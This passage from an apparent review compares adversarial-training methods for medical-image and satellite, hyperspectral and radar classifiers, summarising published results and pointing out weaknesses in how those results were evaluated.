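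Correcting a few hundred wrong labels among the hardest images would probably do little for robustness and might do more for clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested nearly the reverse by using random labels, which hardly affected robust accuracy but clearly lowered clean accuracy.

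## Comparison with standard adversarial training on medical images

Medical datasets contain many wrong labels, rare subtypes and weak classes, which make it harder to decide which images should get more weight. A rare cancer may have only a few training scans, and experts can disagree about how to label borderline ones. Much of the medical research compares adversarial training with ordinary training, which leaves open how to treat unstable images. However, some researchers have given each image its own perturbation budget, and one comparison includes GAIRAT.

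### Small datasets, uncertain labels and few classes

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that privacy, cost and the rarity of some conditions keep medical datasets small and unbalanced. Anatomy varies little between patients, so medical images are more uniform than everyday photographs. The region that determines the diagnosis often covers only a few pixels.

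Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, trained one of their networks on about 1,130 mammographic lesions, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If GAIRAT put nearly all the weight on 28 images in every batch of 128, only about 250 of these lesions would have much influence on training at any time, and a network could easily memorise them.

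Medical labels can also be uncertain. Pathology reports confirmed the labels of the mammographic lesions, but radiologists labeled lung nodules by consensus when there was no such report. GAIRAT's weights could give a mistaken consensus label a large influence on training. Softening the labels of hard images seems to suit this problem better, although Lee and colleagues tested it only on everyday photographs.

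Many medical tasks have just two classes, such as cancer and no cancer. On a balanced test set, a network that gives the same answer for every image scores 50% under any attack, so a robust accuracy near 50% is little evidence of robustness. Part of AutoAttack also can't be used on two-class tasks, because its DLR loss requires a third-highest class score.

### Standard adversarial training on CT, mammograms and MRI

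Joel and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16 networks on CT scans of lung nodules, mammograms, brain MRI scans and two sets of non-medical images. A PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowered accuracy by 48 to 69 points on the medical images but by only 4 on CIFAR-10. This limit is about half a grey level on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and about a sixteenth of the standard limit for CIFAR-10.

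Image size and low baseline accuracy may contribute to this fragility, along with the medical content. The CT and MRI images measured 224 by 224 pixels, giving them 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. In a linear model with weights of equal size and a weight vector of fixed length, the same change per pixel would move the score seven times as far. The CT and mammography networks were also only about 75% accurate without an attack, so many images probably lay close to the decision boundary.

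Adversarial training recovered much of the lost accuracy:

| | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 75.41% | 76.43% | 93.64% |
| Ordinary training, PGD at 0.002 | 26.92% | 27.68% | 24.32% |
| Adversarial training, PGD at 0.002 | 67.72% | 63.39% | 87.20% |

These are gains of 40.8, 35.7 and 62.9 points. The preprint's text gives larger gains for CT and MRI, but they don't match the accuracies it reports. After adversarial training, accuracy under attack was still 6 to 13 points below the original accuracy without an attack. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) also concludes that adversarial training rarely restores baseline performance.

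Half of each training batch consisted of images attacked with seven-step PGD and half of unaltered images. This differed slightly from the standard procedure and resembles selective training with a random choice of images. Joel and colleagues also found the result very sensitive to the training budget. Too small a budget added little robustness, and too large a budget stopped the network from learning.

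The attack probably makes the networks look more robust than they were. As the budget grew, the ordinary networks' accuracy levelled off at 23.57% on mammograms and 6.36% on MRI, exactly the shares of images that they misclassified without an attack. The attack probably pushed each image away from the network's own prediction instead of its true label. With two classes, that reverses every prediction, so the misclassified images become correctly classified. An attacker who knew the true labels would leave those images alone, and accuracy would fall to about zero. The same effect may inflate the accuracies after adversarial training.

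### Referring unstable images to a radiologist

Joel and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation was needed to change the prediction on each test image. They then removed the most sensitive 20% of images from the test set and measured the original network's accuracy on the rest. The last two rows below follow from the first two.

| | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all test images | 75.41% | 76.43% | 93.64% |
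| Accuracy on the most stable 80% | 81.31% | 80.13% | 98.82% |
| Accuracy on the most sensitive 20% | about 52% | about 62% | about 73% |
| Share of all errors in the most sensitive 20% | about 39% | about 33% | about 85% |

The gains of 3.7 to 5.9 points support sending unstable images to a radiologist. On MRI, a radiologist who checked the most unstable fifth of the images would see about 85% of the network's mistakes, compared with 20% for a random fifth. The gains are not evidence for training on hard examples or for removing them from training, because the network never changed.

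Running an attack may be a slower way than necessary to find the most unstable images. Selecting images by the network's confidence, which takes one forward pass to compute, might find many of the same ones, but Joel and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

### Retraining against universal perturbations

PGD creates a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the network's prediction on most images, so an attacker can prepare it in advance. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) tested whether retraining could protect networks against such patterns.

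The network was retrained in five rounds. Each round began by generating ten patterns against the current network. One of them, chosen at random, was added to each image in a random half of the training set. The network then trained for five epochs on the full set and was tested with a new pattern. The fooling rate is the share of test images whose predicted label the pattern changes.

| Images | Classes | Training images | Fooling rate before | Fooling rate after |
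|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 4 | 7,840 | 70.2% | 13.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 1,800 | 81.7% | 46.7% |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 7,000 | 92.2% | 82.1% |

Retraining did not lower accuracy on clean images, but its protection was very uneven. Even on retinal scans, the network misclassified about 40% of attacked healthy eyes, mostly as diabetic macular oedema. Healthy eyes made up a quarter of the test set, so they account for most of the 13.1% of attacked scans that the network still misclassified.

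On skin lesions, the attacks kept exposing new weaknesses in the network. A new attack pattern pushed most images towards one diagnosis after the third round, another after the fourth and melanoma after the fifth. The network seems to have learned to resist particular patterns without becoming robust in general. Standard adversarial training might do better, since it doesn't reuse a small set of patterns.

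Retraining worked better against patterns designed to produce one chosen diagnosis. Before retraining, a pattern made the network classify about 95% of skin lesions as melanoma. Afterwards, the network classified about 30% as melanoma, compared with 10% without an attack. On retinal scans and chest X-rays, the attack no longer raised the share of images classified as the target class.

### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

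Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, tried to avoid the loss of clean accuracy by changing the network's batch normalisation. This operation rescales each signal a inside the network with the mean μ and standard deviation s for the batch, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

γ · (a − μ) / s + β

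Clean and attacked images produce different signals, so a single set of these values may suit neither group well. Han and colleagues kept a separate set for each group and shared all the other weights. At each training step, they added the loss on the clean images to the loss on their attacked versions.

Han and colleagues measured performance on clean images by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. With a single set of values, adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on small collections of knee MRI and lung CT scans, and lowered it less on CheXpert, which has 191,027 training X-rays. With separate sets, the AUC did not differ significantly from that of ordinary training on any of the three collections.

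The network with a single set detected an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and a collapsed lung about as well when trained on a tenth of CheXpert as on all of it. The network with separate sets kept improving as the training data increased.

However, the network may get its clean accuracy from one set of settings and its robustness from another. Han and colleagues report that the loss surface changed dramatically when they switched between the two sets, and that only the set for attacked images gave the smooth surface that adversarial training produces. A hospital that doesn't know whether someone has tampered with a scan can't tell which set to use.

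Selective methods might also benefit from separate normalisation, because they mix clean and attacked images in every batch. Han and colleagues attacked every image, so their experiments don't test this.

Adversarial training also had a benefit unrelated to attackers. Six radiologists rated, from 0 to 5, how well maps of the most influential pixels pointed to the disease. On X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for ordinary training, 2.20 for adversarial training and 2.69 for adversarial training with separate normalisation. On knee MRI, the corresponding ratings were 0.49, 0.74 and 2.17, so most of the improvement came from the separate normalisation.

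### Adding augmentation to uniform training

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, looked for robustness to both attacks and ordinary changes in image quality. Their method, RTDA, treats all images alike. It attacks each one with PGD, makes another copy with random alterations, including changes in contrast, and minimises

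CE(attacked) + λ · JSD(clean, altered, attacked)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the network's three predictions differ. This makes RTDA similar to TRADES, with the altered copy as a third version of the image that must get the same prediction.

Standard adversarial training was more robust than RTDA on two of the three datasets. It led by 3 to 5 points on chest X-rays under the stronger attacks, and it also led on lung ultrasound, where RTDA lost some clean accuracy. RTDA was more robust on mammograms, up to a test budget of 8.

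A weak baseline may explain much of the mammogram result. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained with a budget of only 0.15 on that dataset, less than a fiftieth of the largest budget at which RTDA led. At most test budgets, standard adversarial training was no more than about 5 points more robust than ordinary training. A larger training budget might have improved it considerably.

The 3,119 ultrasound frames came from just 195 videos, and neighbouring frames can be nearly identical. If frames from one video end up in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by memorising them. The paper doesn't report whether the split kept each video's frames together.

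### Smaller budgets for fragile skin lesions

Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification*, favour weaker attacks on fragile images, much like the adaptive budgets that other researchers tried on everyday photographs. Their method, DPAAT, first attacks every image with the same budget ε and records the rise in its loss, ΔLᵢ, which Li and Spratling call its adversarial vulnerability. It then compares each rise with the batch average, ΔL̄. If the first attack used its full budget, the paper's rule for the new budget simplifies to

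εᵢ = ε · (2 − ΔLᵢ / ΔL̄)

With ε = 0.3 and an average loss rise of 1, an image whose loss rises by 1.5 gets a perturbation budget of 0.15, and one whose loss rises by 0.4 gets 0.48. An image whose loss rises by 2 gets no perturbation. For larger rises, the formula gives a negative budget, and the paper doesn't explain how to handle it.

Li and Spratling drew the opposite conclusion from this score, that the most vulnerable images need more protection.

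DPAAT also adds a loss meant to keep predictions on attacked images close to those on clean images. The printed formula appears to have the wrong sign, since its value is 0.69 when two fully confident predictions agree and 0 when they completely disagree. Minimising it would push the predictions apart, so the experiments presumably used the opposite sign.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three types of skin lesion, with 800 training and 299 test images of each. The table gives averages over six networks. Iterated FGSM is another attack that takes repeated gradient steps.

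| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Iterated FGSM, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 69.1% | 62.3% | 51.6% |
| Equal loss on clean and attacked images | 70.2% | 59.8% | 44.1% |
| DPAAT | 70.7% | 64.7% | 54.4% |

DPAAT beats standard adversarial training by 1.6 points on clean images and by 2 to 3 points under attack. Li and colleagues also tested its two parts separately on two of the networks. The individual budgets alone raised clean accuracy but left robustness about the same as in standard training, and robustness was highest with both parts together. The experiment therefore supports using smaller budgets for fragile images mainly to protect clean accuracy.

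### Increasing-margin training

*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) also gives each image its own budget, but adjusts it gradually. Every image starts with a small budget E. After each epoch, the program attacks the image within that budget and updates it:

- If the attack fails, E grows by a fixed step.
- If the attack reaches the decision boundary at distance d, E becomes (E + d)/2.

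If an image has a budget of 10 and the boundary is at 6, its budget shrinks to 8, then 7, then 6.5. If training moves the boundary further away, the attack fails and the budget grows again. The aim is to let the margins of both classes expand until they meet in the middle. A large fixed budget could push a scan past that point, where its original label may no longer be right.

IMA also selects images. For each correctly classified image whose prediction the attack can change, a binary search finds a point on the decision boundary, and the network trains on both that point and the original. Images that withstand the attack or that the network already misclassifies contribute only their clean loss. A mislabelled scan therefore receives no extra emphasis when the network's prediction disagrees with its label, unlike in GAIRAT.

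The IMA paper tested the method on lung CT images from patients with and without COVID-19, using 2,022 images for training and 400 for testing. Perturbation budgets are measured in the Euclidean norm, and a perturbation of length 5, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel by about 6 on a scale from 0 to 255. All attacks use 100-step PGD.

| Training | Largest training budget | No attack | Budget 3 | Budget 5 | Budget 10 |
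|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 95.75% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Uniform | 10 | 93.50% | 89.50% | 83.50% | 53.50% |
| Uniform | 30 | 85.25% | 1.50% | 2.00% | 5.00% |
| IMA | 30 | 91.25% | 87.75% | 83.25% | 57.00% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 30 | 90.00% | 81.50% | 64.25% | 16.00% |
| GAIRAT | 30 | 92.50% | 72.50% | 50.25% | 12.50% |

The uniform method trained on clean and attacked images with equal weight. With a budget of 10, it did about as well as IMA, given that sampling error alone is about 2 points on a test set this small. The budget mattered far more than the method, since uniform training with a budget of 30 produced almost no robustness.

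IMA's main advantage is that it finds suitable budgets in a single run. The budget of 10 for uniform training came from the margins IMA estimated. The IMA paper concludes that uniform training should be good enough for this application if the budget is right, and that it takes much less computation.

The evidence is better for medical segmentation, in which a network outlines an organ. On 35 test scans of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, IMA had an average Dice score (the overlap between the predicted and true outlines) of 74.0 without an attack and 49.1 at an attack budget of 10. The uniform run that did best at that budget scored 69.2 without an attack and 41.1 under attack. IMA also had higher average scores under attack on heart and prostate scans, but those test sets contained only three and five scans.

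Li and colleagues found less benefit on skin lesion images with a related method that uses nearly the same rule for expanding and shrinking budgets. The method's accuracy was 0.6 points higher than standard adversarial training's on clean images, but 0.5 points lower under PGD and 3.3 points lower under iterated FGSM.

### What the GAIRAT result means

The COVID-19 comparison tests whether giving unstable medical images more weight makes a network more robust. At an attack budget of 5, GAIRAT was 33 points less accurate than the best uniform run and scored about the same as a network that gives every scan the same answer.

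But that uniform run had a much smaller training budget. With the same budget of 30, uniform training scored 2% and GAIRAT 50.25%. GAIRAT also trained for 100 epochs instead of 40, because it had not converged after 40. The result therefore shows only that the weights could not make up for a badly chosen budget, not that they did harm. A fairer test would also train GAIRAT with a budget of 10.

Friendly adversarial training is a closer comparison because it used the same training budget and number of epochs. It weakens the attack on vulnerable images, and it scored 14 points higher than GAIRAT at an attack budget of 5. This suggests that avoiding the hardest attacks during training helps, at least when the training budget is too large. The advantage could be much smaller with a suitable budget.

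Joel, Hirano, Han, Li, Martínez-Martínez and their respective colleagues don't test methods that give unstable images more weight. One experiment on 400 scans is too little evidence to recommend such methods for medical images or to reject them.

### Pitfalls in chest X-ray tests

A single robustness figure can mislead, as in Hirano and colleagues' experiment on chest X-rays. Retraining lowered the fooling rate from 81.7% to 46.7%, but much of this apparent improvement came from the network missing pneumonia instead of confusing the two classes. The retrained network classified most attacked X-rays as normal. Half of the test images showed pneumonia, so a network that classified every attacked image as normal would have a fooling rate of about 50%. Accuracy for each class would have clearly shown this bias towards normal.

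Overall accuracy is even less informative when a disease is rare. Only 2.4% of CheXpert images show pneumonia, so a network that never diagnoses it is 97.6% accurate, with or without an attack. The AUC avoids this problem, but it is reliable only with enough positive cases. Han and colleagues found that their adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable on pneumonia than ordinary ones, and suggested that the shortage of cases may be the reason.

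Testing on images from the same source as the training images can also hide weaknesses. On CheXpert's own test images, Han and colleagues' adversarially trained network with separate normalisation matched or beat the ordinary CheXpert network on most findings. On 22,433 X-rays from another collection, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network on an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

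Robustness to attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to ordinary differences between X-ray machines. When Martínez-Martínez and colleagues increased the contrast of their chest X-rays, the probabilities from standard adversarial training became much less reliable, even though it withstood strong attacks best. RTDA did better, but it had been trained on similar contrast changes. A fair test would use X-rays from a machine that wasn't used in training any of the methods.

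## Comparison with standard adversarial training on satellite and radar images

Searches of the preprint literature found no study on satellite or radar images that gives individual unstable images more weight, attacks only those images or shields the network from them, whereas the medical studies included one comparison with GAIRAT. Asante and colleagues tested AGAT only on handwritten digits and everyday photographs. The closest match is a method for hyperspectral images that emphasizes rare classes. The other studies compare standard adversarial training with methods that also treat all images alike, but their results help explain why predictions on satellite and radar images are unstable.

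### Why a budget for photographs may not fit

A colour photograph has three values per pixel. A hyperspectral image has a value for each of many narrow wavelength bands, often more than a hundred, and together these values form a spectrum that helps identify the material on the ground. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Echoes that reinforce or cancel one another give the image a grainy pattern called speckle.

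With 103 bands, an image has 34 times as many values as a colour photograph of the same size. The same change to each value therefore does more damage, almost six times as much in a simple linear model. Neighbouring bands tend to have similar values, so an attack that raises one band by 8/255 and lowers the next by the same amount stays within the budget but produces a jagged spectrum that few real materials would have.

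In radar images, speckle is stronger where the image is brighter. A budget of 8 grey levels may therefore be smaller than the natural variation on a bright vehicle and larger than the whole signal in its shadow.

The budget may also be set for the wrong kind of attack. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) points out that an attacker can hardly break into a radar system and edit its pixels, but could place a few reflecting objects near the target. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) simulated such reflectors on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Three reflectors put nearly all their energy into about 96 of an image's 7,744 pixels, which works out at roughly 90 grey levels per affected pixel, so a budget of 8 excludes this attack.

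They trained the same network in three ways and measured its accuracy:

| Test | Ordinary training | Training with PGD | Training with reflectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.1% | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| PGD, budget 4/255 | 41.9% | 86.5% | 13.4% |
| Three reflectors | 8.1% | 10.9% | 46.3% |

Training with PGD gave almost no protection against reflectors, and training with reflectors made the network more vulnerable to PGD. This suggests that a selection rule based on PGD could miss the radar images on which the network most needs training, although nobody seems to have tested this.

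Attacks on optical satellite images can also look natural. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) added computer-generated fog and adjusted its pattern to fool the network. The network assigned the attacker's chosen class to 97.7% of images in one dataset and 99.9% in another.

### From satellite scenes to hyperspectral images

Satellite scene classification gives one label, such as "airport", to a whole image. An early defence by Xu, Du and Zhang (2021) trains the network first on clean images, then on clean and attacked images with equal weight. *Towards Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Images* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the defence's results on optical and radar images as promising, but *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) still lists robustness to attacks as an open challenge. In *On the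 Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked networks that do a harder task, comparing images of the same place from two dates, and found that altering one image could also corrupt the prediction for the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested the 2021 defence on Pavia University, a hyperspectral dataset with 103 bands and nine types of ground cover. They trained a ResNet-18 using five-step PGD with a maximum perturbation of 8/255, then added the two parts of the defence separately and together. The last row shows their own remedy, which adds random alterations to the training images.

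| Training | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 97.1% | 75.3% | 72.9% | 231 seconds |
| With an equal loss on clean images | 97.2% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 271 seconds |
| With clean training first | 88.0% | 37.0% | 30.6% | 374 seconds |
| With both | 86.8% | 28.8% | 25.2% | 380 seconds |
| With random alterations | 99.8% | 94.1% | 94.2% | about eight times as long as standard |

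Both parts of the older defence did harm. Zhang and colleagues think the extra training on clean images made the network too confident on them and less able to generalise under attack. If so, selective adversarial training could have the same problem, because it leaves most images in each batch unattacked. This is an inference, because the network in this experiment still trained on an attacked version of every image.

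### How attacks distort a spectrum

Standard adversarial training did badly on two of the nine classes. Under attack, its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 65.6% on bare soil and from 99.7% to 81.2% on meadows. It stayed at 90% or above on every other class.

The network mostly mistook soil for meadow, although their spectra normally look different. Grass absorbs blue and red light and strongly reflects near-infrared, so its curve is low in the first 70 bands and rises sharply in the last 30, while the curve for soil is fairly flat. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks lowered the first 70 bands of soil pixels and gave the curve an upward slope, which made it look more like grass. Attacks also weakened grass's small green peak and made all the curves jagged.

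The trained network mistook 1,097 of 4,729 clean soil samples for meadow and made no other errors on them, so distortion at test time can't fully explain the confusion. Attacks added 832 errors, and in only about half of these was soil mistaken for meadow. Training on distorted soil may have taught the network a poor boundary that also affects clean soil.

Class size could also contribute. Meadow is the largest class in Pavia University, and in Salinas, a farmland dataset, errors under attack were also concentrated in a dominant class, one of the vineyard types. A network that can no longer recognise a spectrum may default to the most common class.

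Similar classes cause much the same problem in colour photographs, as the confusion between cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 shows, although Zhang and colleagues present the imbalance as one that colour images don't have. Only the way the attack produces the similarity seems specific to hyperspectral images.

### Random alterations against extra weight for rare classes

The remedy, AT-RA, uses RandAugment, an existing method that applies random alterations such as rotation, shifting and changes in contrast. Zhang and colleagues removed three operations that don't suit hyperspectral data. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 21.3 points. For soil, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 97.4% on attacked images and from 76.8% to 99.5% on clean ones. Hardly any alteration helped much by itself, but robustness improved as the number of types grew.

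These figures may be somewhat optimistic. Pavia University is a single aerial scene, so test pixels can lie next to training pixels. The eightfold training time would also allow a stronger baseline, such as a larger network.

A later version of the study introduces AT-HARL, which attacks every image but adds two loss terms, one focused on the spectra of rare classes. The table averages the published results over six networks made for hyperspectral images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 50-step PGD.

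| Dataset | Standard adversarial training | AT-HARL | AT-RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas | 97.5% / 59.9% | 97.6% / 65.9% | 99.4% / 72.9% |
| Houston | 97.2% / 57.0% | 96.7% / 63.0% | 97.5% / 67.5% |
| Washington | 97.5% / 74.2% | 98.1% / 82.7% | 98.1% / 87.4% |

Both methods beat standard training, but AT-RA, which treats all images alike, gained more on average. AT-HARL was more robust than AT-RA in 5 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset.

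Increasing the strength of the rare-class term ninefold lowered accuracy under 50-step PGD on all four datasets in the study, including a drop from 52.0% to 29.2% on Houston. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the rare classes. This is some evidence against weighting unstable examples heavily, although the method emphasises whole classes, and rare classes are not necessarily unstable.

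Even at its best settings on Houston, AT-HARL scored only 31.6% under AutoAttack.

### Training radar classifiers

Standard adversarial training needs labels, and labelled radar images are scarce. MSTAR has only 2,747 training images. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes unsupervised adversarial contrastive learning (UACL), which begins without labels. UACL makes a randomly altered copy of each image, then attacks the original so that the network's internal representations of the two differ as much as possible. It trains the network to make these representations similar again. Finally, the network learns the classes from clean, labelled images.

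UACL scored 95.1% on clean MSTAR images and 80.9% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 86.2% and 79.1% for standard adversarial training with the same ResNet-18. Adding fast single-step adversarial training after UACL raised its scores to 97.0% and 95.4%. With only a tenth of the labels, the gap in clean accuracy was larger, with UACL at 64.5% and standard adversarial training at 42.8%. Ordinary training scored 77.2%.

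The attacks in these tests were weak, however, because Xu, Sun and colleagues created every adversarial example against the undefended network and then tested the defended ones on it. A proper test would attack each defended network directly. On a second dataset, with 86 test images of ships, the network with standard adversarial training classified exactly 60.5% correctly both without an attack and under each of the nine attacks, so these attacks probably had little effect on it. UACL may be especially likely to do worse under a direct attack, because its last stage of training uses only clean images.

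Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, attacked their networks directly, with 20-step PGD at 8/255. After standard adversarial training, three networks scored between 92.3% and 97.6% on clean MSTAR images and between 75.4% and 83.8% under attack. The most robust, a small network designed for radar, scored 94.8% on clean images and 83.8% under attack. Its clean accuracy is about the same as UACL's, and its accuracy under attack is slightly higher on a harder test. The networks differ, but UACL's advantage in clean accuracy may come largely from a weak baseline.

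Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FACTUAL*, used labels from the start. Their program makes two altered copies of each image, then attacks one with PGD and the other with simulated reflectors on the target. The network learns similar representations for all images of the same class, attacked or not, by minimising

−(1/|P(i)|) · Σ over p in P(i) of log[ exp(fᵢ · f_p / τ) / Σ over a ≠ i of exp(fᵢ · f_a / τ) ]

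Here fᵢ is the representation of image i, P(i) is the set of other images in its class, and τ controls how heavily the loss weights the closest matches. Training then continues with an ordinary classification loss on both clean and attacked images. FACTUAL scored 99.7% on clean MSTAR images and 89.6% under PGD.

FACTUAL's comparison with earlier methods is unreliable. Wang and colleagues list standard adversarial training at 60.5% both with and without an attack, but Xu, Sun and colleagues reported that result for ships. The MSTAR figures are 86.2% without an attack and 79.1% under attack, which reduces FACTUAL's lead under attack from 29 points to about 10. The comparison also omits UACL with single-step training, which scored 95.4% under PGD. FACTUAL also had the advantages of a larger network, a ResNet-50, and 27,000 training images cropped from the original set.

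### What a selection rule would find

None of these studies ranks individual images by instability, so what follows is inference.

AT-RA classified 97.4% of attacked soil correctly at the same budget. No training method could do this if the attacks destroyed the information that separates the classes. Most of these pixels were therefore unstable because of what the network had learned, and better training could fix that. Giving them extra weight might also have helped, but changing the training images for every class worked without any ranking.

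Some hyperspectral pixels may be unstable because they cover more than one material, such as soil and grass, and their spectra are mixtures. Suppose soil reflects 25% of red light and grass 5%, and the classifier draws its boundary halfway, at 15%. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can shift the value by about 3 percentage points, so it can succeed only on pixels that are between 34% and 66% soil. Such a pixel has no single correct label, so a softer label would make more sense than extra weight. Zhang and colleagues didn't test mixed pixels, but estimates of how much of each material a pixel contains could show how many unstable pixels are mixed.

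Wickramasinghe and colleagues blame noise and low contrast for the sensitivity of radar classifiers. Speckle noise can't be the whole cause, because Peng and colleagues found large differences between networks on the same 1,000 images. With a perturbation budget of about 1.4/255, PGD fooled two networks on every image but another on only 5% of them. Ranking images by how difficult they are for one network may therefore be a poor guide to which are difficult for others.

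Many of these perturbations are also fragile. A weaker PGD attack fooled eight networks in 42.4% of cases overall, but in only 5.7% after a smoothing filter was applied. An image that appears unstable under PGD could therefore be quite safe in a radar system that filters its images first. The filter reduced the success rate of reflectors much less, from 53.7% to 43.0% for a single reflector.

*SRAW-Attack* (2026) found that radar classifiers often rely on the background instead of the target, which can make them look robust. A rule that selects the most unstable examples would skip images whose predictions are stable for this reason, even though the network has learned the wrong features from them.

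AGAT's score has another problem with radar images, because its random alterations include left-right flips. Radar shadows always fall on the side away from the antenna, so a flip can put them where the radar could never produce them. A high score might then only mean that the network has learned how radar images work. Comparing two radar images of the same target, taken moments apart, would better measure sensitivity to speckle.
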